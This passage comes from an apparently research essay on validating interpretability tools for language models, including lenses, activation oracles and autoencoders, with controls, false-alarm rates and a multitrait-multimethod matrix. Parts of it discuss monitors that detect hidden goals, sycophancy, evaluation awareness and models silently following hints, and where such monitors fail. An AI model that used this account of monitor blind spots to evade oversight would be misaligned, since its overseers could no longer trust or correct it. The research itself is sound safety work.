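Reconstructions from the states at every token position were almost perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. Reconstructions from one state scored only 6 to 13, depending on which model did the reconstruction, but they often kept the gist. For example, a phrase about "moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" was reconstructed as a move to the Emirates Stadium in the same year.

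Li and colleagues then gave the reconstructed texts and the questions to an ordinary copy of Llama. With the reconstructions from all positions, it averaged 0.64, the same as the trained verbaliser. With the better of the two sets of single-state reconstructions, it averaged about 0.3, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. So a verbaliser could reach these scores by reconstructing the text and answering from it, a strategy known as *text inversion*, though the experiment doesn't show that any verbaliser works this way.

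*Building Better Activation Oracles* recommends giving oracles at least 20 positions, but giving a verbaliser more states also makes inversion easier. In one of the paper's tests, an Activation Oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its average mark rose from 1.26 out of 5 with only the last state to 2.10 with the last 50, which was better than a copy of the target given the full text. The paper attributes the gain to information being spread over many tokens. That may be right, but 50 consecutive states probably also contain the text they came from almost word for word.

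### When the target and the verbaliser know different things

Li and colleagues invented 72 people to separate the target's knowledge from the verbaliser's. Each person had a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. The researchers trained the target on 500 generated biographies and interviews per person. Then they gave the target only "My name is" followed by a person's name, and asked the verbaliser about that person.

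The dataset has three versions. In the first, the facts fit the name, so a reader could guess some of them. In the second, the facts are shuffled among the people. In the third, all the names and facts are made up. The scores below are for Llama, averaged over the six attributes.

| Version | Example | Text only | Trained verbaliser | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Mohammad Aziz, Pakistan, cricket | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
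| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, France, skiing | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Made up | Gravos Brixuna, Veloria, Zephyrball | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trained verbaliser almost stopped working once the facts no longer fitted the names. When it read a target trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts more often than the shuffled ones, so for Mohammad Aziz it was more likely to say Pakistan than France. Most of Patchscopes' remaining success came from sports and board games. Li and colleagues think these successes were guesses, since those categories have few likely answers and each output is another attempt.

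They also reversed the test by teaching made-up facts to the verbaliser but not to the target. A faithful verbaliser should then score zero. Averaged over the six attributes, the trained verbaliser scored 0.27 and Patchscopes scored 0.37. When both models had learned such facts, the scores were 0.24 and 0.35, so the verbalisers did no better when the target contained the information. Guessing accounts for some of this because each attribute had at most ten possible answers, but a score that comes from guessing or from the verbaliser's own memory isn't evidence about the target.

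The zeros for the made-up people are harder to interpret. The verbaliser would have had to produce *Zephyrball*, a word it had never seen. The target could complete sentences about these people, but it may not have retrieved their favourite sport when it read only a name.

### Secrets that are not in the text

Karvonen and colleagues, who work on verbalisers, replied to this work by building their own set of 100 invented people with shuffled facts. They tested Activation Oracles trained only on activations from the original models. On three open models, the oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. On Claude Haiku 3.5 the figure was 35%, but oracle training made no clear difference. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the target models store these facts robustly, because the targets answered over 80% of open questions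 correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

Their results on models that keep a secret word are stronger evidence, because the word isn't in the prompt. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. They also acknowledge that the oracles often guess wrong and rarely indicate uncertainty.

A neater control keeps the text the same and changes the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to a *natural language autoencoder*, a newer method that trains a verbaliser together with a second model, which has to rebuild the activation from the verbaliser's description. The researchers gave the same text to three copies of a model, each trained to keep a different secret word. The verbaliser, trained on the original model, gave a different answer for each copy.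 The text and the verbaliser's knowledge were the same each time, so the differences must have come from the activations. The same control would work for a lens, but it only covers content that someone has trained into a model, so it shares the limits of other tests on model organisms.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* includes the reverse test, which keeps the model fixed and changes the context. It takes states from the same tokens in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ in a meaningful way. An oracle that only recovers the tokens at those positions would fail, but one that reconstructs some of the earlier text could pass, because the states also carry information about that text.

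### Randomised networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time didn't correct for the number of tests, so they found areas of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, and proposes running every analysis on networks that can't contain the mechanism in question.

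The simplest version randomises the network's weights $B$ times and repeats the whole analysis on each copy. If $T$ is the method's score on the trained network and $T_b$ its score on copy $b$, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

This is a *p*-value, which is small if randomised networks rarely score as high as the trained one. Its minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 randomised copies and about 0.01 with 100.

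The paper tries this on three uses of linear probes, with 100 randomised copies. Probes on every layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the randomised copies. When probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. In the third experiment, probes on a small Pythia model predicted the coordinates of places from their names. Probes on the input embeddings, before any layer had run, explained about 45% of the variation. Randomising the layers but keeping the embeddings reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained network did significantly better than that by its final layers.

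The meaning of a failure against randomised copies depends on the claim being tested. The paper notes that the other BERT layers still contain information about parts of speech, much of it from the embeddings. This failure is therefore evidence against the claim that those layers computed the information, but not against the claim that they contain it.

The paper also cites work that used sparse autoencoders and found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights, so a list of sensible-looking words from a lens is weak evidence too.

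Randomising the whole model would be too easy a test for the logit lens, because a random unembedding returns random words and any sensible reading would pass. A harder test would keep the trained embedding and unembedding matrices, randomise the layers between them, and recompute the lens if it depends on those layers, as the J-lens does. If *spider* still ranked high on the web-spinning prompt, the embeddings of "spins" and "webs" would be enough to explain that.

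*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a randomised network "a low bar". It raises the larger problem that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. The two small models in the earlier worked example have this problem. Comparing either with a randomised copy wouldn't show which one uses the spider to arrive at "8", but an intervention would.

### False-alarm rates

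Pass@k, the score for known intermediate steps, ignores false positives, so a lens also needs a *false-alarm rate* for each concept, which is the share of prompts without the concept on which the lens still reports it. Researchers should measure this rate with the same rule that users will apply. If a user looks at the top ten words at 25 layers, *spider* in any of those 25 lists counts as a false alarm on a prompt without that concept. If *spider* wrongly appeared in 1% of the lists at each layer and the layers were independent, it would appear at least once on 22% of prompts. Real layers are correlated, so the actual figure would be lower.

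The rate matters most for rare concepts. Suppose a share $\pi$ of prompts involve the concept, and the lens reports it on a share $H$ of those and a share $F$ of the others. The share of its reports that are correct is then

$$\frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)F}$$

If 1% of conversations involve a hidden goal, and a lens reports one in 80% of those and in 5% of the rest, only about 14% of its reports are correct.

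Prompts on which the concept is known to be absent are hard to find. One solution is to use secret-word models, since each model's word can serve as a control for the others. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counts how often each model's descriptions mention its own word and each of the others. Wrong words were rare except for *book* and *song*. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *book* appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with a different secret word. Without this check, the verbaliser would have seemed especially good at detecting *book*.

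For ordinary prompts, researchers could use questions that have the same answer but require different intermediate steps. "The number of planets in the solar system is" also leads to 8, so a *spider* reading there would suggest that the lens derives *spider* from the answer. A prompt asking how many letters are in the word "webs" is a less clear-cut control, because the model may well represent spiders when it processes "webs". A *spider* reading would then be correct, though unrelated to counting legs.

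AUROC alone doesn't give the false-alarm rate, because it doesn't depend on any particular threshold. In a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), *Building Better Activation Oracles* found that an oracle was right 50% of the time but had an AUROC of 0.83. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, but the gap between the scores for "Yes" and "No" still separated the cases well. Using an oracle as a monitor would require setting a threshold on other data and measuring the false-alarm rate there. Donnelly and colleagues guarded against a similar bias by asking their oracle about "evaluation or deployment" in both orders.

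Sampling several answers can also reduce false alarms. On secret words, the same paper's oracle was right 46.6% of the time. Among answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but these covered under a fifth of the cases. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence on the same kind of task. For free-text answers, agreement among 20 samples worked best, and five known secret words were enough to tune it. They recommend having the oracle score each possible answer directly if an auditor can list the answers beforehand. Agreement doesn't protect against a verbaliser that tends to output *book* whatever the activation, because it will probably do so in most of its samples.

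### What a monitor gains over the transcript

Someone monitoring an AI system can usually read its transcript, so a lens or verbaliser is only useful to them if it adds information. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes training a text-only version of its oracle, which received the preceding text instead of the activations. This version performed about as well as the oracle, but the paper doesn't consider this one early run strong evidence. It also notes that even a consistent tie would only mean that oracles are no better than text for monitoring. They would still be useful for finding out whether a particular activation contains some information, or for auditing other models.

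Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that some questions can't favour the activations. If the transcript settles which account of a conversation is true, then

$$I(\text{truth}; \text{description}) \le I(\text{truth}; \text{activation}) \le I(\text{truth}; \text{transcript})$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. Each step can lose information but can't add any.

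To measure how much is lost, Denamganaï wrote a true account of each of about 95 conversations and several false ones that changed one or two details. A judge model then ranked the accounts using different kinds of evidence. Since the wording might give the true account away, Denamganaï also had the judge rank them with evidence from the wrong conversations, and used that score as a floor:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

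For example, a score of 0.44 with a floor of 0.30 is a gain of 20%. The judge gained 92–100% with the transcript. With descriptions from natural language autoencoders, it gained 12% on Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% on Gemma-3-12B. It gained 19% with an Activation Oracle's answer and at most 7% with the logit lens's words. The descriptions were good enough to identify the right conversation, but not to get its details right. The oracle answered one general question without seeing the accounts, so a monitor who could ask about the disputed details might do better.

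The training score of these autoencoders wouldn't have revealed the problem. Suppose the verbaliser consistently swapped the meanings of its words and the second model learned to swap them back. It would rebuild the activation just as well, but a human reader would get false descriptions.

Activations could be more useful for questions that the transcript doesn't settle. Denamganaï, for example, reran multiple-choice questions without the hint in their prompts to test whether the hint had caused the model's answer. A linear probe found this information in both models' activations, but judges who read the output of any of the three text-producing methods recovered little of it, and the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint.

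One forum commenter reports a similar test, in which a J-lens detector had to recognise when Qwen2.5-7B was silently following a hint. It scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a detector that used only weighted word counts from the text. This lead was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. As a control, the commenter ran the lens on the same questions without hints but kept the original labels. The commenter describes the result as chance performance, but the score was 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659, which excludes the chance score of 0.5. Something about the questions, such as their difficulty, may predict when the model follows a hint, and could account for part of the 0.746. This is weak evidence either way, since it comes from one person's test of one small model.

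## Comparing several methods on several kinds of content

A control such as a text-only baseline rules out one way a single method can go wrong. Campbell and Fiske's matrix of traits and methods tests for several at once. Published comparisons of lenses cover only parts of such a matrix, mostly agreement between methods on one kind of content.

### Where the lenses agree

Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit lens, tuned lens and J-lens in pairs at each layer of Sonnet 4.5. To measure whether two lenses use similar directions for the same token, they averaged the cosine similarity over the vocabulary. They also measured whether the two lenses return similar words on ordinary text.

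| Depth | Directions | Words returned |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Logit and tuned lens similar (about 0.9); J-lens nearly at right angles to both | No two lenses agree |
| 38–58% | J-lens and logit lens rise from near 0 to about 0.7 | The top token still rarely matches |
| 62–92% | J-lens and logit lens stay similar | J-lens and logit lens converge; the tuned lens stays apart |
| Last few layers | All similarities approach 1 | All three return the same top token |

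Two vectors can point in similar directions and still decode to different words. If their cosine similarity is 0.7, about half of each vector's squared length lies outside the direction of the other. That is enough to reorder a ranking of many thousands of tokens, especially where several have close scores.

The J-lens and the logit lens always agree at the last layer because both reproduce the model's output there. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that the Jacobian at that layer is the identity matrix. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, leaves the last layer out of its analysis for this reason. An average that includes the last layer will overstate how well two lenses agree.

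*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) counts the prompts on which each lens detected a word that the model Minerva-7B had suppressed. The last two columns can be calculated from the other three.

| Depth | J-lens | Logit lens | Disagreements | J-lens only | Logit lens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 14 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 35–61% | 23 | 20 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 61–94% | 25 | 21 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
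| 94–100% | 17 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the first band, the totals are close (14 and 12), but both lenses flagged only 8 of the 18 prompts that either one flagged. The paper concludes that the J-lens is most valuable in the later layers, where it detected everything the logit lens did and a little more. But the extra detections count in its favour only if they are correct, since a lens that over-reported suppressed words would produce the same pattern.

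### Agreement with methods of other kinds

Agreement is better evidence when the second method doesn't use the unembedding. On the arithmetic prompt in Opus 4.5, for instance, edits built from average states took effect at the same depths where the J-lens showed the corresponding numbers.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-lens with natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in sentences. They took about 94,000 positions at the start of Opus 4.6's turns in auditing transcripts. A language model that read the autoencoder's descriptions flagged 198 of these positions as showing unstated evaluation awareness. The J-lens score was the average log-probability of *fictional* and *simulation*, minus the average for a hundred unrelated words. This score separated the flagged positions from 594 others with an AUC of 0.853.

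Steering the model towards or away from treating the conversation as a test also changed the score as expected. Rewriting test prompts to read like real use lowered the score on all eleven prompt sets, significantly on eight.

This is decent convergent evidence, because one method scores two words and the other writes a description. But it doesn't make the two methods interchangeable. The autoencoder flagged only 0.2% of positions, so a J-lens score threshold that wrongly passed 5% of the rest would pick out about 4,700 extra positions.

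The result also depends on which words the score uses. On real users' conversations, the J-lens readout that Donnelly and colleagues took from Anthropic's work predicted their evaluation marker with an AUC of 0.676, compared with 0.821 for their longer word list. Two teams that both report using "the J-lens" may therefore be computing different scores.

In another comparison, Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated auditor either J-lens or autoencoder readings and asked it to assess eighteen claims about six transcripts. The results were similar on four transcripts. In one of the other two, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and the model replied in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model had taken the user to be Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The J-lens returned nothing related to Russia at those positions.

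The J-lens auditor loses points for this on the benchmark, scoring 6.0 out of 10 against 9.9, but the benchmark's correct answers came from earlier work with the autoencoder. The J-lens may have missed the concept, particularly since the auditor saw only one layer, or the autoencoder may have produced it without any basis in the model. Finding out which would require a test that favours neither method, such as editing the model's representation of the user's nationality and checking which language the model replies in.

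### What a percentage of agreement leaves out

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit lens to estimate when a model settles on an answer during its written reasoning. It counts the model as committed at any step where the lens gives the correct answer a probability above 0.3. To validate the lens, the paper compares it with Patchscopes on 8,864 steps. The two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps at middle layers and 74.7% at final layers.

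In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens did not. At middle layers, this happened on 24.4% of steps, and the reverse happened on 0.0%. Li, Yang and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is a conservative estimator, but a logit lens that never found the answer would give the same figures.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

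Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two methods gave their yes-or-no readings independently. If the logit lens finds the answer on a share $x$ of steps, Patchscopes finds it on $x + 0.244$, and

$$p_e = x(x + 0.244) + (1 - x)(0.756 - x)$$

Kappa is 0 when $x = 0$ and peaks at about 0.54 when $x$ is near 0.38. So 75.6% agreement could mean anything from no agreement beyond chance to a moderate amount, depending on how often the logit lens found the answer. The cases where only Patchscopes found the answer are also ambiguous, since the layers above the pasted state may have computed it.

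In all four comparisons, the logit lens and a tuned lens agreed on at least 99.2% of steps about whether the answer was detectable. This is less impressive if the answer was rarely detectable, because two lenses that each detected it on 0.4% of steps, but never on the same step, would also agree 99.2% of the time. The paper presents the result as confirmation that the logit lens's assumption of linearity causes no systematic bias, but the tuned lens relies on much the same assumption, so agreement between them can't test it.

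The paper also lists "discriminative validity" among its checks, in the sense that its measure of alignment between commitment and written reasoning ranged from 0.044 to 0.916 across models and benchmarks rather than staying at the top or bottom of the scale. *Discriminant* validity in psychometrics would require evidence that the measure doesn't track something else.

In the same paper, the alignment measure had a correlation of only 0.05 with how often models committed early. This helps show that alignment and early commitment are different quantities, but it doesn't validate the lens, because both come from the same lens readings.

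### When two lenses disagree about one state

The model Huginn-3.5B runs the same four blocks of layers repeatedly, and then two final blocks, called the coda, to prepare the output. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) decoded its states as it answered arithmetic questions, using the logit lens and a *coda lens*, which passes the state through the two coda blocks before the unembedding.

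After the fourth block, the logit lens returned words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens returned digits from the same state. After the first block, the logit lens returned mostly digits, and the coda lens returned words such as "answer" and "clarification".

The two lenses disagree even though both end in the same unembedding. The coda lens probably works on the fourth block's output because that is the only block whose output the coda normally receives. It shows that the numbers are still decodable there, whereas someone with only the logit lens might have concluded that the model drops them every fourth block and recovers them afterwards.

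Lu and colleagues then looked for intermediate results, such as the 6 in 2 × 3 + 1, on 67 questions that the model answered correctly. To avoid the inconsistency between blocks, they used each lens only after the block where it best matched the final prediction. With both lenses, the final answer ranked above the intermediate result in the early rounds, but the order reversed around the sixth round on most questions. They found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning.

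The agreement between the two lenses here is weaker evidence than it looks, because selecting blocks by their match to the final prediction favours states in which the final answer already ranks high. The intermediate result might have been clearer after a block that this selection left out.

### Why a shared unembedding weakens agreement

The formulas show what the three lenses have in common. Let $u_v$ be the unembedding vector for token $v$. Leaving out the normalisation step, the token's scores are

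$$\text{logit lens}: \; u_v\cdot h$$

$$\text{tuned lens}: \; u_v\cdot h \;+\; u_v\cdot(A - I)h \;+\; u_v\cdot b$$

$$\text{J-lens}: \; u_v\cdot h \;+\; u_v\cdot(J - I)h$$

All three scores contain $u_v \cdot h$. If a word's unembedding vector is unusually long, or happens to point in the same direction as an unrelated part of the state, this term can push the word up all three lists. The closer $A$ and $J$ are to the identity matrix, the more the lenses repeat the same calculation, and the agreement this produces is shared method variance.

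The earlier example of a hidden goal in 1% of conversations, where only about 14% of a lens's reports were correct, shows how much this can matter. Add a second lens with the same hit rate (80%) and false-alarm rate (5%), and count only the cases that both report. If their errors are independent, the share of correct reports rises to

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8^2}{0.01 \times 0.8^2 + 0.99 \times 0.05^2} \approx 72\%$$

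If the two lenses always make the same errors, it stays at 14%. Real pairs will fall in between, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show where.

Measurements can agree closely with each other and still tell us almost nothing about what they are supposed to explain. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They recorded how much attention each model paid to each sentence, then removed the sentences one at a time and measured how much the answer changed. Among five open models, one model's attention typically explained about 90% of the variation in another's attention, but only about 0.5% of the variation in how much removing a sentence changed the other model's answer.

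The pairs of methods below are listed from least to most independent. This proposed order is based on how the methods work, because no one has measured how much their errors overlap. The middle of the list is debatable.

| Pair | What the two methods share |
|---|---|
| Logit lens and tuned lens | The unembedding, and almost the same directions in early layers |
| J-lens and logit or tuned lens | The unembedding |
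| J-lens and Patchscopes | The model's own later layers and unembedding, though Patchscopes runs them on a different prompt |
| J-lens and template lens | A link to what the model is about to say |
| J-lens and trained verbaliser | The hidden state, from which the verbaliser may reconstruct the text |
| J-lens and mean-difference probe | The hidden state, if the probe comes from separate prompts |
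| J-lens reading and the effect of an edit built without a lens | Only the model and the prompt |

The template lens doesn't use the unembedding, but it ranks below the probe because it relies on states in which the word comes next. Gurnee and colleagues show that if hidden states were Gaussian, using these states would give approximately the J-lens direction.

### Shared methods in AI benchmarks

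In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured shared method variance in AI benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, such as reasoning or refusal.

One analysis predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a score format, such as multiple choice. The coefficient for format was 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for concept. When the format variable recorded only whether a language model had graded the answers, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

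Their results on social bias resemble Campbell and Fiske's example of the interviews about fathers and bosses. One benchmark's tests of racial and gender bias produced more similar rankings than two different benchmarks' tests of gender bias did. But some benchmarks behaved as intended. A benchmark for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) was much more closely related to others of its kind than to benchmarks for reasoning or knowledge.

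The unembedding may affect lenses much as score format affects benchmarks. To find out, researchers would have to measure more than one kind of content with each lens.

### An invented matrix for lenses

Suppose a team has 300 prompts, each with a known intermediate concept, next token and topic. For the web-spinning prompt, these are *spider*, *8* and *animals*. The team applies the tuned lens, the J-lens and a mean-difference probe at a layer and token position chosen beforehand.

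A lens's score for a word is the word's raw score minus the average for a fixed list of control words. The probe's score is how far the state extends along the concept's direction, which the team built from other prompts. No word may count towards two kinds of content on the same prompt. *Silent Dissent* similarly removes tokens that belong to two roles in the same item.

All the correlations below are invented. "Step" means the intermediate concept, and bold values compare the same content across methods.

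| | Step, tuned | Next, tuned | Topic, tuned | Step, J-lens | Next, J-lens | Topic, J-lens | Step, probe | Next, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next, tuned | .80 | | | | | | | |
| Topic, tuned | .41 | .46 | | | | | | |
| Step, J-lens | **.24** | .09 | .11 | | | | | |
| Next, J-lens | .48 | **.55** | .20 | .26 | | | | |
| Topic, J-lens | .07 | .09 | **.42** | .24 | .19 | | | |
| Step, probe | **.25** | .09 | .09 | **.63** | .15 | .08 | | |
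| Next, probe | .53 | **.64** | .23 | .08 | **.49** | .08 | .20 | |
| Topic, probe | .04 | .04 | **.46** | .13 | .03 | **.57** | .21 | .16 |

The tuned lens's score for the intermediate step correlates .80 with its own score for the next token, but only .25 with the probe's score for the step. This violates Campbell and Fiske's condition that two methods' measurements of the same thing should correlate more strongly than one method's measurements of different things.

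Easy prompts don't explain most of the .80 correlation. The model may represent both the step and the answer strongly on easy prompts, which would raise all scores together, much as larger models do better on almost every benchmark in Kearns's analysis. But the probe's scores for the step and the next token correlate only .20 on the same prompts.

The tuned lens's score for the *step* follows the probe's score for the *next token* (.53) about twice as closely as it follows the probe's score for the step (.25). The tuned lens's score for the step, *spider*, probably reflects mostly how strongly the state predicts the next token, *8*. A quirk of the tuned lens, such as giving higher scores to everything on some prompts, wouldn't produce this pattern, because the probe doesn't share the quirk. Holding the probe's next-token score constant would lower even the .25 to about .17.

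The J-lens does better, since its score for the step correlates .63 with the probe's and only .26 with its own score for the next token. The tuned lens still looks like a good measure of the next token, because its next-token scores correlate .55 and .64 with those of the other two methods. These scores fail the same condition as its step scores only because the two sets correlate .80 with each other, probably because of a problem with the step scores.

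*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) applied such a matrix to personality tests given to language models and required each convergent correlation to exceed the related discriminant ones by more than 0.40 on average. By that rule, the J-lens and the probe would pass for the step (.63 against an average of .11), while the tuned lens and the probe would fail (.25 against .19). The 0.40 threshold is arbitrary, and that study compared two questionnaires, which have more in common than a lens and a probe do. A team could still use such a rule if it chose the threshold before seeing the results.

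The low .25 might also come from noisy scores. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the matrix to ergonomic assessments, says each measure's reliability should be higher than any correlation in the table. Repeating a lens measurement doesn't test its reliability, because the same state always gives the same reading. The team could instead reword the prompts or refit the lens on different text.

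The matrix itself gives a rough lower limit on reliability. If errors are independent, the correlation between two scores can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The .80 implies that the tuned lens's step score has a reliability of at least .64, and the .63 implies at least .40 for the probe's. Even at these minimum reliabilities, the two step scores could correlate at about .5, twice the .25 in the table.

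### Proposed checks for each kind of claim

A lens reading can support four claims, and each needs different evidence. Researchers already use most of the tests in the table, but matching them to claims this way and requiring a reading to pass both checks in its row is a proposal, not an established standard.

| Claim | Convergent check | Discriminant check |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | The lens closely matches the model's output on new text | It does better than always predicting the model's average output |
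| Presence | The lens and a probe built from separate prompts agree about the concept | Both follow the concept more closely than the next token or topic, with few false alarms |
| Use | A swap and an ablation both change the answer as predicted, including along a direction found without the lens | Equal-sized edits to other concepts have much less effect |
| Disposition | The reading predicts how often the model says the word across many continuations | It still does so after accounting for the next-token prediction and any mention of the word in the prompt |

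For predictability, agreement with other lenses would add little, because the final output is already the right criterion.

Testing for presence mainly requires a matrix like the invented one, with at least one method that doesn't use the unembedding. In small systems with known hidden states, Ostrow and colleagues measured how closely each J-lens direction matched the directions that decode its own state and those that decode the other states. This comparison provides both convergent and discriminant evidence. In a full-sized model, researchers would also need control prompts with the same answer but a different intermediate step, such as the planets prompt.

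To support a claim that a model uses a direction, researchers should fix the strength of the edit before seeing the results. Li, Yang and colleagues tried four strengths of what they call ablation and reported whichever changed the answer's probability most. At strength 1, the edit removes the state's component along the answer's direction, but at strength 10 it replaces that component with one nine times as large pointing the opposite way. In one case, the model's output became repeated fragments of a word. The change in accuracy at such strengths is poor evidence that the model normally relies on the answer's direction.

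The evidence on disposition shows why the discriminant check is necessary. Gurnee and colleagues asked models to pick something from a category, such as sports, and found that the J-lens's ranking of candidates just before the answer closely matched the model's own ranking. At that position the word is the next token, so the result doesn't distinguish a disposition to say it from an ordinary next-token prediction.

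They also found that naming a concept somewhere in the prompt made it appear in the J-lens on most trials, almost as often as an instruction to concentrate on it did. A reading of *orange* while the model copies an unrelated sentence is therefore only weak evidence that the model is following an instruction to think about citrus fruits. The concept appeared much less often when the prompt called it irrelevant, so the readings don't depend on mention alone.

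### Objections to the matrix

One objection is that this comparison would take too much computing time. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on H200 chips to produce their benchmark data. Comparing lenses on several kinds of content should take much less, because a single run of each prompt provides the hidden states for every method. The J-lens needs little text to fit, and fitted versions for several open models are available online.

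Probes take more work, since each concept needs its own prompts. Gurnee and colleagues used a few hundred runs per word for their template lens. At 300 runs each, directions for 50 concepts would take 15,000 runs on short passages, which most research groups could manage. Writing good prompts is probably more work than running them, and testing fewer methods doesn't reduce it. A team that can't run the whole matrix could keep two methods and two kinds of content, as long as the methods are far apart in the ranking.

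The objection that there are too few independent methods is harder to answer. Most lenses share the unembedding, and all decoders read the same hidden state. Desai and colleagues had a similar problem because few benchmarks had been validated, so they compared each benchmark with the whole group meant to measure the same concept. For lenses, such a group would consist mainly of closely related methods, and averaging them would hide the error they share. It would be better to take one method from each family and treat three related lenses as roughly one vote. Even a lens and a probe might both respond to some unnamed concept that usually accompanies *spider*. An intervention could reveal this if it changed the answer in a way the label didn't predict.

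Methods may also disagree because they legitimately measure different things, as the tuned lens and the J-lens do in Barez and colleagues' account. Gurnee and colleagues showed such a difference between the J-lens and probes. When they told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, *python* rose by several standard deviations in the J-lens, but a probe for real Python code, with its J-lens components removed, barely moved. When the model read a sentence in the past tense, a probe for tense rose by six standard deviations, but *past* stayed far down the J-lens's list.

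The probe measured a property of the text, while the J-lens measured which words the model was ready to use, so their different results don't show that either method failed. Removing the J-lens components from the probe made some difference more likely, but it doesn't explain why real examples changed the probe's reading so much more than the instruction did.

This objection limits which correlations researchers should expect to be high. The J-lens and a probe for text properties belong in the same row of a matrix only if both are supposed to measure the same thing. But researchers have to specify what each method measures before they compare the results. Otherwise, they could explain away any disagreement by saying that the methods measure different things. A researcher who describes the tuned lens as a measure of the next token can accept the .25 correlation in the invented matrix, but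 can't then cite the lens's reading of *spider* as evidence that the model had thought of a spider.
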